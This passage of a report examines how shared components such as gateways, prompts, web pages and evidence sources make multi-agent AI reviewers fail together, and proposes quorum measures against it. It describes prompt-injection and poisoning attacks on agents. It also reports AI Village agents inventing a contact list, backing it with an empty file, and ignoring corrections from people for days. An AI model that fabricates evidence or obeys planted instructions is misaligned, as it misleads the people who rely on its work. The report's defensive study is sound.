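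A model's memory is also a poor check on the laboratory's own storage rules, because no model learned them in training. The laboratory could compare the solvent's hazard class with the regulator's register, or have someone read the label on the drum. These checks are useful if their errors have different causes from those in the knowledge base. If the supplier printed the label from the same data sheet used in the knowledge base, the label will repeat any errors in that sheet.

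## Voting among agents that read the same evidence

An organisation may have several agents review an important action and go ahead only if enough of them approve. The chemistry laboratory could have three agents check each solvent order and place it if two agree. The vote corrects an error that only one agent makes. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik note in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) that if errors are independent and each agent does a little better than chance, the majority's error rate falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. Their theory leaves out correlated failures, which should be expected when agents read the same evidence.

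### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tried the same idea long before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, separate teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. This works well only if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of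 a program they had already tested thoroughly.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed together. There were 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer after rounding. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, and even the most experienced real-time programmer made mistakes that others also made. Knight and Leveson suggested that people working separately may make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not attribute the shared mistakes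 to the specification.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless. Its supporters still objected, and the two complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had misdescribed their work.

### When a vote makes things worse

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why independent work does not produce independent failures. Let θ be an input's chance of defeating a version, meaning the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on that input. Two separately written versions both fail on it with probability θ × θ. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

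P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the square of the average failure rate, which is the usual estimate for independent failures. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. The usual estimate is right only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that θ is 0.5 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest. A single version fails on 0.5% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.005² of inputs, or one in 40,000. But both actually fail on a quarter of that 1%, which is one input in 400, or 100 times the independent estimate.

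The same reasoning applies to whether a panel of reviewers is safer than one reviewer. If 1% of cases are hard and the rest are easy, the panel's error rate depends on how many reviewers get a hard case wrong.

| Chance that a hard case misleads a reviewer | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30% | 0.22% | 0.16% | 0% |
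| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 60% | 0.60% | 0.65% | 0.68% | 1.00% |
| 90% | 0.90% | 0.97% | 0.99% | 1.00% |

In every row, each reviewer is right more than 99% of the time, but voting helps only in the top row. Eckhardt and Lee prove that a majority vote is, on average, at least as good as a single version if no input makes more than half of the versions fail. Even then, voting may help less than expected. In an example with assumed figures, the hardest inputs made only 10% of programs fail, but it took 17 versions to reach the failure rate that the formula for independent failures predicted for five.

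### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 models, each running in one of five scaffolds such as Claude Code or Codex. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 tests.

On a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, whereas about 115 times would be expected if they failed independently. Most of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

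Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across every possible group of three. But more than half of the 387 average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two members of a group would usually outvote it. The worst groups failed 419 times, apparently because at least two of their members had the same bug.

All these programs received correct data, but a reviewing agent may receive a false reading. If most agents would believe that reading, the case belongs near the bottom of the table.

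### Fault roots and the structural cut

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) propose judging a quorum (the panel of reviewers that votes on an action) by how many separate faults it would take to get a bad action approved.

One starts by listing the fault roots, which are the original faults that could lead reviewers to approve wrongly. They include a stale reading, a corrupted document, a broken tool, or a mistake by one reviewer alone. An instruction can be a fault root too. As *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out, a shared instruction can bias several agents towards the same error, and if more than half of them give the same wrong answer, a majority vote has to select it. For each root, one then records its exposure, meaning the set of reviewers it can reach. The structural cut, written κ, is the smallest number of roots that together reach enough reviewers to approve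 the action:

κ = min |C|, where the roots in C together reach every member of some group that can approve

Suppose the laboratory has five agents review an order.

| What the agents read | Approvals needed | Structural cut |
|---|---|---|
| Three read the supplier's page, one the regulator's register, one the drum's label | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Two read the page, two the register, one the label | 3 of 5 | 2 |
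| As in the row above, plus two agents with new sources of their own | 3 of 7 | 2 |
| The same seven agents | 5 of 7 | 3 |

If one root reaches every reviewer, the cut is exactly one, however many reviewers there are. That root also reaches every group that could approve, so a single fault is enough. The cut can't be zero, because a group needs at least one member to approve.

The third row shows that adding voters does not raise the cut if the number of approvals needed stays the same, even when the new agents have excellent sources. Any three of the original five agents can still approve the order by themselves. A false page and a false register could mislead enough agents before the new ones arrived, and they still can. The laboratory has to require more approvals or replace agents that share a source. (In Eckhardt and Lee's panels, the number of votes needed rises with the number of versions,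 which is why larger panels sometimes helped.)

A cut of two means that no single fault on the list can get an unsafe action approved. He and Yu prove this under three conditions: approving an unsafe action always counts as an error, every such error comes from a fault on the list, and the record of each agent's exposures is complete.

An arrangement with a lower cut can be much safer against false evidence, because the cut does not measure how likely the sources are to be wrong. Suppose a register is wrong once in a million entries, and two other sources are each wrong once in a hundred. An agent that reads only the register has a cut of one. Two agents that each read one of the other sources, and must both approve, have a cut of two. But even if those sources' errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases, 100 times as often as the register.

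### Deleting a database replica

He and Yu illustrate the problem with a proposal to delete a replica, a copy of a database that answers some of its queries. The safety rule allows this only if nobody is using the replica and it is less than five seconds behind the main database. Three queries are running, but a monitoring service falsely reports zero. Three reviewers who all read that report would have good reason to approve the deletion, whichever models they run on. Two other sources, a log of network traffic and the database's own transaction status, show that the replica is in use. If each reviewer had a different source, only one would see the false reading, and the other two could outvote that reviewer.

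They then simulated panels of three reviewers in which two approvals were enough, and introduced one fault into the evidence.

| Panel | Structural cut | Unsafe approvals in faulted runs |
|---|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 1 | 97.3% |
| Three models, shared evidence | 1 | 96.8% |
| One model, separate evidence | 2 | 6.7% |
| Three models, separate evidence | 2 | 6.7% |

He and Yu simulated the reviewers without using a language model. Each reviewer erred at random with a probability they had set, and the results follow largely from those settings. Error rates of about 90% for a reviewer who sees the false reading and 4% for one who does not would produce nearly the same figures. With shared evidence, at least two of the three reviewers would be misled in 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97.2%, of runs. With separate evidence, only one reviewer would see the false reading, and at least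 one of the other two would also have to err, which happens in about 0.9 × (1 − 0.96²), or 7.1%, of runs.

The simulation therefore can't show whether separate evidence protects better than separate models. Three "models" that read the same evidence differed in little more than their labels. He and Yu also excluded faults in the models from this comparison. If they had included a blind spot shared by all copies of one model, the third panel's cut would have been one.

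Separate evidence also made the problem more visible, because the simulated reviewers disagreed in 90.8% of faulted runs, compared with 25.8% when copies of one model shared their evidence. This follows from the simulation's settings too, but it would probably hold for real agents as long as most of them believe what they read.

To find out what real models do, He and Yu wrote a benchmark of 120 tasks, 80 with an unsafe proposal and 40 with a safe one. Each task comes with three packages of evidence, and in the unsafe tasks one package is false. They published the benchmark without running it on real models.

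### Experiments with real models

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports the closest test. An attacker misled a worker agent, which then wrote a report for an aggregator, an agent that draws conclusions from other agents' work. Five different aggregators were wrong in 94.7% to 98.0% of cases when they had only the report. When they also had the original record, they made no errors in 780 cases. The choice of aggregator therefore mattered much less than the evidence it had. However, this was a cascade, in which an error passes from one agent to the next, and the original record was correct. A false record would have reached both the worker and the aggregator.

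In a smaller test in the same study, the system was wrong in 15 of 40 cases without a verifier. A verifier that made the worker quote the original record reduced this to three, and one given only a warning that the stored material might be unreliable reduced it to one. The difference between three and one could be due to chance. Such a warning may help even without more evidence, but it could also lead the verifier to reject sound reports.

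Other studies keep the evidence the same and change the model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared models that judged claims from a fixed set of evidence. The errors of Google's Gemma and the larger of two Qwen models, from Alibaba, were more alike than those of the two Qwen models. Adding a second judge improved the results most when its errors differed from the first judge's, whether or not the two judges came from the same company.

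*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that using models from different families did not consistently produce different errors. But the average correlation between different models' errors was 0.24, somewhat lower than the 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges trained in the same way from the same base model.

Such correlations also depend on the grader. If a grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, every model that gave it will seem to have made the same error. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the correlation between errors by models from six laboratories fell to 0.21 under a provisional rescoring.

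A second model was clearly useful in *Viva La Vida* (2026). Agents tried to solve an open mathematical problem, and two verifiers, one running on GPT and one on Gemini, checked their attempts. On three of 12 occasions, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT rejected. A system with only the Gemini verifier would have announced a solution all three times.

A proof contains what a verifier needs to judge it, so one model can find a flaw that another missed. But if a supplier's page gives the wrong hazard class, even a very good second model may find nothing on the page that reveals the mistake. Different models are therefore most useful against reasoning errors, and different sources against false information. Adding more models soon helps little. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that a third model raised the share of problems found in its code reviews only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

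*Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) studies model diversity and evidence diversity together, but on one of its benchmarks it compares models on 30 questions and evidence on 180. He and Yu's benchmark would allow a more direct comparison, because it varies both models and evidence on the same tasks.

### Reports that hide a shared source

Reviewers often explain their votes, and another agent may read the explanations before it decides. If several explanations draw on the same page, that agent may give the page too much weight, as some models did with the identical news reports that Metales and colleagues showed them. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), adding copies of a record shifted the models' judgements in all eight combinations of model and subject tested. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) points out that different wording is not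 a sign of different evidence.

Reviewers can also influence each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that move towards what seems to be the group's opinion, which makes that opinion look stronger to the next agent. In He and Yu's benchmark, reviewers vote without seeing each other's evidence or identities. The laboratory could do the same with almost no extra effort.

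### The cost of separate evidence

Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing each version. Another reviewing agent is cheap for the same reason, but another source of evidence, such as a second monitoring system, may not be. Somebody has to set it up, keep it running and work out which system is right when the two disagree. They may disagree often even when nothing is wrong, for example because they took readings a minute apart.

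Real sources are also seldom interchangeable in the way they are in He and Yu's benchmark, where each correct package contains enough information to judge the proposal. A log of network traffic might show whether anyone is using the replica but not how far it is behind the main database. A reviewer with only that log would have to guess or decline to judge.

The number of separate sources needed to prevent a single faulty source from getting a bad order approved depends on the voting rule. If any two of the laboratory's three agents can approve an order, three sources are needed, because a fault in a source that two agents share could get the order approved. If all three agents must approve, two sources are enough. However, requiring all three approvals blocks more safe orders. If each agent wrongly rejects 4% of safe orders, independently of the others, together they would block about 12%.

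He and Yu's proposed controller also limits the work by calculating the cut only when the panel has voted to approve. A rejection stands without further checks. An organisation could reserve separate evidence for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data. Finding the exact cut is easy for five reviewers, but it can take a computer a very long time for large panels with many overlapping sources.

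### Shared ancestors that nobody has recorded

The accuracy of a calculated cut depends on the list of faults used to calculate it. In He and Yu's example, two reviewers must both approve, and each uses a different data service. The cut appears to be two until somebody discovers that both services query the same database, which lowers it to one. He and Yu prove that finding another shared ancestor can lower the cut or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. An incomplete list can therefore make a panel look safer than it is, but cannot make it look less safe.

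The cautious response to an unknown is to assume the worst. He and Yu's controller treats an unknown connection as shared, and *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026), which uses the same measure, says that a system must reject a reviewer whose exposure is unknown instead of treating it as free of faults. Applied to every unknown, either rule would make most panels useless, because any two agents might have learned the same falsehood in training, and the laboratory's agents may all use one gateway. Someone therefore has to decide which faults to count, and the cut means little unless they also state which faults they left out.

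Provenance records can show which page each agent read, but they usually don't show where the page's author got the information. The records can also be false, and an attacker who invents separate origins for two copies of a document will raise the calculated cut.

Testing also cannot make an organisation sure that its agents fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two agents should fail together no more than once in a million orders, even a hundred thousand test orders without a joint failure would be weak evidence that they meet that limit.

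Testing for a particular connection is easier. The laboratory could put a wrong hazard class into a test copy of the supplier's page and see which agents change their answers. This could expose a dependence that the records had missed, such as when an agent gets the page's contents through another tool. But the laboratory can test only sources that it already suspects and is able to copy and alter.

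## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the ten cases, several agents shared a dependency other than a model, and a single fault in that dependency could affect them all. The cases differ in how often this happened, who could repair the fault and whether using a different model would have helped.

| Case | Shared component | How the fault entered | Failed together or only exposed | How long it lasted | What revealed it | Who could repair it | Would another model help? |
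|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Gateway | Attackers published releases with stolen credentials | Together, if they installed the release | Hours, but some stolen keys worked for months | A bug in the malware, then security scans | LiteLLM and PyPI, though victims had to replace their own keys | No |
| LangChain | Framework | Programmers left out a safety step | Exposed | Two and a half years | A researcher reading the code | LangChain, then each user by updating | A little |
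| MCP launch setting | Development kit | Applications passed on strangers' commands | Exposed | Continuing in the kit | Researchers testing products | Each application's developers, or the kit's maintainers | Rarely |
| OpenClaw | Defaults, templates and skills | Owners copied unsafe settings, and attackers uploaded skills | Mostly exposed | Weeks to months | Internet scans and audits | OpenClaw, then each owner by updating | Not for open panels, perhaps for skills |
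| Grok and Claude Code | System prompt and scaffold | The company changed them | Together | 16 hours for Grok, 4 to 34 days for Claude Code | Users | xAI and Anthropic | Unknown |
| Irregular's tests | Test environment | A contractor left an internet connection open | At different times, in rare runs | Months | A search of old records | Irregular | Partly |
| Pravda network | Web pages | A network of sites republished propaganda | Now and then, when users asked | Since 2022 | Investigators and chatbot audits | Each answer engine separately | Partly |
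| Commercial seeding | Web pages | Companies and experimenters posted them | Some engines, within days | Days after deletion on one engine | The people who planted the pages | Each answer engine separately | Partly |
| Poisoned knowledge bases | Document collection | Researchers planted passages | Only on chosen questions | Until someone removes them | Planned experiment | The collection's owner | Partly |
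| Voting on shared evidence | The source behind several votes | Researchers added a false reading | Together, in a simulation | One decision | A separate source | Whoever assigns the sources | Hardly |

Few of these faults made many agents fail at once, and the clearest examples in working products, Grok and Claude Code, each involved one company's models. The LiteLLM releases affected agents running on many different models, but the releases stole keys and did not change the agents' answers. Nobody has yet documented agents from different companies making the same wrong decision in ordinary work because of a component they shared.

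The closest example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people kept telling them it did not exist. The error began with one agent, so this was partly a cascade, but the shared file helped the error persist, and the mix of models did not stop it.

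People found the faults in working systems when they noticed a frozen computer, a large bill or an offensive post, or when they went looking for flaws in the code. None were found because two agents disagreed, so an organisation that investigates only when its agents give different answers would have missed nearly all of these cases. It would do better to monitor costs and network connections as well.

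Changing the model helps mainly against faults that a model could detect and reject, such as a page with false information or a hidden instruction. How much it helps depends on which models are used and what else they can read.

### Pinning against patching

LiteLLM's history in 2026 shows the drawbacks of both pinning a package and always taking the newest version. Suppose two laboratories install the gateway from PyPI. One pins version 1.82.6 in March and never changes it, while the other reinstalls the newest version once a day, at no fixed time.

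| Date in 2026 | Release | Pinned to 1.82.6 | Updated daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Malicious 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Safe | 3% to 12% chance of infection |
| After 30 March | 1.83.7 repairs the SQL flaw and the MCP test flaw | Keeps both flaws | Repaired within a day |
| Early July | 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 disrupt prompt caching | Unaffected | Possibly higher bills for several days |
| 21 October | Malicious 1.107.0 | Safe | 7% chance of infection |

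Each percentage is the time the malicious package was available divided by 24 hours. March has a range because accounts differ on whether its package was available for 40 minutes or three hours. Over the year, the daily updater has a 10% to 19% chance of installing at least one malicious release. A build system that reinstalled everything each hour would certainly have installed the October release and probably the March one.

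The laboratory that pinned its software avoids all of that, but its software has two publicly known flaws that remain unpatched from the spring until at least October. If outsiders can reach its gateway, the chance that one of them exploits a flaw in those months could easily exceed 19%. Pinning was probably the better choice if only three trusted engineers can reach it.

A laboratory can also pin its packages and update the pinned versions on a schedule. If it had waited three days before installing any release, it would have avoided both malicious ones, which PyPI quarantined within hours, but it would have received security fixes three days late. That delay carries some risk, since attackers began exploiting Langflow's flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure. The laboratory could install urgent fixes immediately, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, so someone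 should first check for a separate security advisory.

Waiting also relies on other people installing the release first. A user whose machine froze discovered the March attack. If every user had waited three days, he might have found it three days later, along with everyone else. The October attack is more encouraging because security companies examined the release as soon as it appeared and did not need a victim to alert them.

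With three agents, the laboratory could update one at a time and compare that agent's answers, costs and network connections with those of the other two. This would have exposed July's caching fault while it affected only one agent. It offers less protection against theft, because malware on one agent can steal any key that agent can access.

### Repairing code and removing pages

Software faults can be fixed permanently. Once users had installed LangChain's December patch, nobody could use the serialization flaw against them again. The MCP and copied-code faults can also be fixed permanently, but many people have to make the repairs.

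Removing a seeded page stops only that page, because its author can easily post the same claim elsewhere the next day. Answer engines therefore need better ways to judge a claim that has only one origin.

### The dispute over software monoculture

Security specialists debated shared software long before AI agents. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society because one flaw could expose most of the world's computers. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They wrote that the NIMDA and Slammer worms spread quickly because the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers". The report was controversial. Its publisher, a computer industry association, had warned against software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, and Geer lost his job after the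 report appeared, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

Geer and colleagues mainly argue that spare machines protect well against random faults, since two machines seldom break at the same moment, but do little against an attack on a flaw that every machine has. Only a mixture of systems limits how far such an attack can reach, much as a farmer who grows several crops will not lose them all to one blight. They were writing about computer worms, but the argument applies equally to a malicious package that many agents download from one registry. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, added that farmers can sustain a monoculture only with ever more energy and fertiliser. Popular agent software similarly needs a steady supply of patches.

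They also objected to lock-in. Microsoft had tied its applications so closely to Windows that customers could not easily leave, so the mix of systems they wanted could not develop. Agents are less locked in to their models, because gateways and MCP make models and tools easy to swap. But that convenience is also why so many agents run the same gateway and development kit.

The argument for shared components starts from the fact that few people can find flaws. A popular gateway attracts security companies, outside researchers and paying customers who demand audits. If a hundred laboratories each wrote their own, most of the gateways would never get an independent review, and each flaw would have to be found and fixed separately. Obscurity is also becoming a weaker defence, since AI agents make it easier to search unfamiliar code for mistakes. On this view, the risk of a shared flaw is worth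 accepting because there are fewer flaws overall and each can be fixed in one place.

A calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 100 laboratories use gateways, and each gateway has a 5% chance each year of a serious compromise that affects all its users. The laboratories could all use one gateway, or split equally among ten that fail independently.

| | One gateway | Ten, equally safe | Ten, each twice as risky |
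|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of laboratories hit in a year | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that any laboratory is hit | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Chance that at least half are hit together | 5% | 0.006% | 0.16% |

Variety replaces a rare disaster with frequent small ones without reducing the average damage, and it increases the average if the less popular gateways are less carefully made. Geer and colleagues have the better argument if losing half the laboratories at once is far worse than losing them one by one, as it would be for hospitals or power companies. But if scrutiny greatly lowers the risk, the defenders of common components have the better argument.

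Whether a second gateway makes a single laboratory safer depends on whether an attacker needs to compromise one agent or several. If the attacker wants to steal a key, a second gateway offers another way to get one, much as extra models gave attackers more chances to exploit LangChain's flaw. But an attacker who needs two agents on separate gateways to approve a dangerous order has to compromise both. If each gateway has an independent 5% risk of being compromised, the chance of that is 0.25%.

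The LiteLLM and Grok cases and Irregular's tests support Geer and colleagues' argument, because in each one a single fault reached many users, or four competing developers, through one supplier. The low overlap between answer engines' citations also supports it, because it probably keeps many seeded pages from misleading several engines at once.

The MCP and copied-code cases, however, show the risk of leaving each project to secure its own code. Developers of at least 17 products made the same mistake separately, and SGLang still had only incomplete fixes more than a year after Meta had repaired the original code. OpenClaw's central fix, by contrast, protected everyone who updated, even people who had copied an unsafe template. But popularity only makes an audit possible and doesn't guarantee a thorough one. LangChain's flaw went unnoticed for two and a half years, and eight of the releases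 that LiteLLM listed as checked for malware had the SQL flaw.

Programs written separately may also be less varied than they look. Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes while working apart, and coding agents later did too. *Risks and Controls* cites work from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of tools on MCP servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If a few coding agents write thousands of small tools, a mistake those agents tend to make could appear in many of the tools, even if they have different owners and share no package.

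The cases suggest that most laboratories are better off sharing well-maintained code but using separate sources of evidence. One patch can fix shared code for everyone, and a second gateway gives thieves another target. Evidence needs separate sources because a patch cannot correct a false page.

A common program can also differ slightly on each machine. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make it harder for viruses and worms to attack. CIO Insight reports that Geer felt "total vindication", though he insisted that the risk from Microsoft's dominance had not changed. Similarly, OpenClaw's setup program creates a different token for each installation, whereas E2B's template gave the same token to every customer who kept the default.

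### Listing what agents share

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the most detailed official advice on securing agents. The directorate wrote it with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

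They recommend keeping a trusted registry of third-party components and consulting official guidance on software bills of materials when buying agents. A software bill of materials, which TechInformed describes as an inventory of a program's components, would help an organisation that has LiteLLM or LangChain only because another package installed it. Some organisations do not know which agents they have. In a survey cited by TechInformed, 82% of enterprises had found unknown agents on their systems, but this is weak evidence because a vendor, Token Security, commissioned the survey.

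A list of packages normally leaves out much of what agents share, such as a function copied from another project, a paragraph borrowed from somebody's instruction file, or a web page that three answers depend on. *Risks and Controls* recommends auditing which agents share a base model, fine-tuning data or prompting strategy, but that omits gateways and search indexes. A useful inventory for the chemistry laboratory would have a column for each agent and a row for each thing they rely on. If the agents used three different models but the same gateway, instruction file and supplier's page, the manager would know to examine those three shared rows first.

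### Versions, keys and a second source

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want third-party components to be "up to date" and agents restricted to an approved list of tools and versions that is regularly verified as secure. Approving a version in effect pins it, so the agencies recommend both updating and pinning, without saying how long to wait before approving a new release. The phased deployment they recommend means giving an agent more access and independence over time, not installing updates in stages. They also recommend a way to return to an earlier version. That would have fixed LiteLLM's caching fault, but it cannot recover a stolen key, and the earlier version may have flaws that the later one fixed.

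The agencies say each agent should have its own keys, and that temporary credentials that expire when the job is done should replace permanent ones. With separate keys, an administrator can see which agent an intruder is impersonating and disable it without stopping the rest. Separate keys are less useful if one gateway stores them all, so expiry would have done more for the victims of the March attack on LiteLLM. An organisation could also keep the keys to its most sensitive accounts out of the shared gateway.

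For important actions, the agencies recommend approval by several agents, and also by a person when the stakes are high. They also advise checking critical facts against multiple sources and having redundant agents check each other's work, but they do not say that those agents should read different sources. Three agents that approve an order after reading the same page have a structural cut of one, and a manager who reads only their summary adds little protection. She should look up the hazard class in the regulator's register, preferably with a tool the agents did not use.

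### Faults that cross organisations

An organisation can follow all this advice and still not know that its competitors have the same problem. *Risks and Controls* covers this in more detail than the agencies do. Gradient Institute wrote it for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it on 10 August 2026. It is not government policy and makes no policy recommendations, so organisations can choose which of its controls to use.

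The options for preventing or detecting shared failures depend on who governs the agents. A single organisation can inspect all its agents and vary their models. When several organisations deploy agents under a common agreement, each probably buys from the same few model providers and cannot see what the others use unless the agreement requires disclosure. *Risks and Controls* suggests that such agreements should require members to report incidents to each other, and that the shared infrastructure should combine members' data to detect failures none of them could see alone. Irregular's clients might have found their common problem months earlier with such an arrangement. On the open internet there is no agreement to enforce, and nobody can find out how many agents rely on the same component.

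*Risks and Controls* describes an imagined attack on a popular tool server. The server keeps returning correct data but adds hidden instructions, which reach agents at dozens of unconnected organisations within hours. The paper suggests that publishers sign their tools, that registries vet tools and withdraw bad ones quickly, and that agents treat everything a tool returns as untrusted. Signing would not have stopped an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October.

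Withdrawing a bad component everywhere is harder still, because no single operator runs all the registries that distribute it. LiteLLM's malicious October release, for example, stayed available longer as a Docker image than on PyPI. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and *Risks and Controls* proposes a similar halt for agent infrastructure. No standards body has yet brought the operators together to build it, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's agents over a false alarm.
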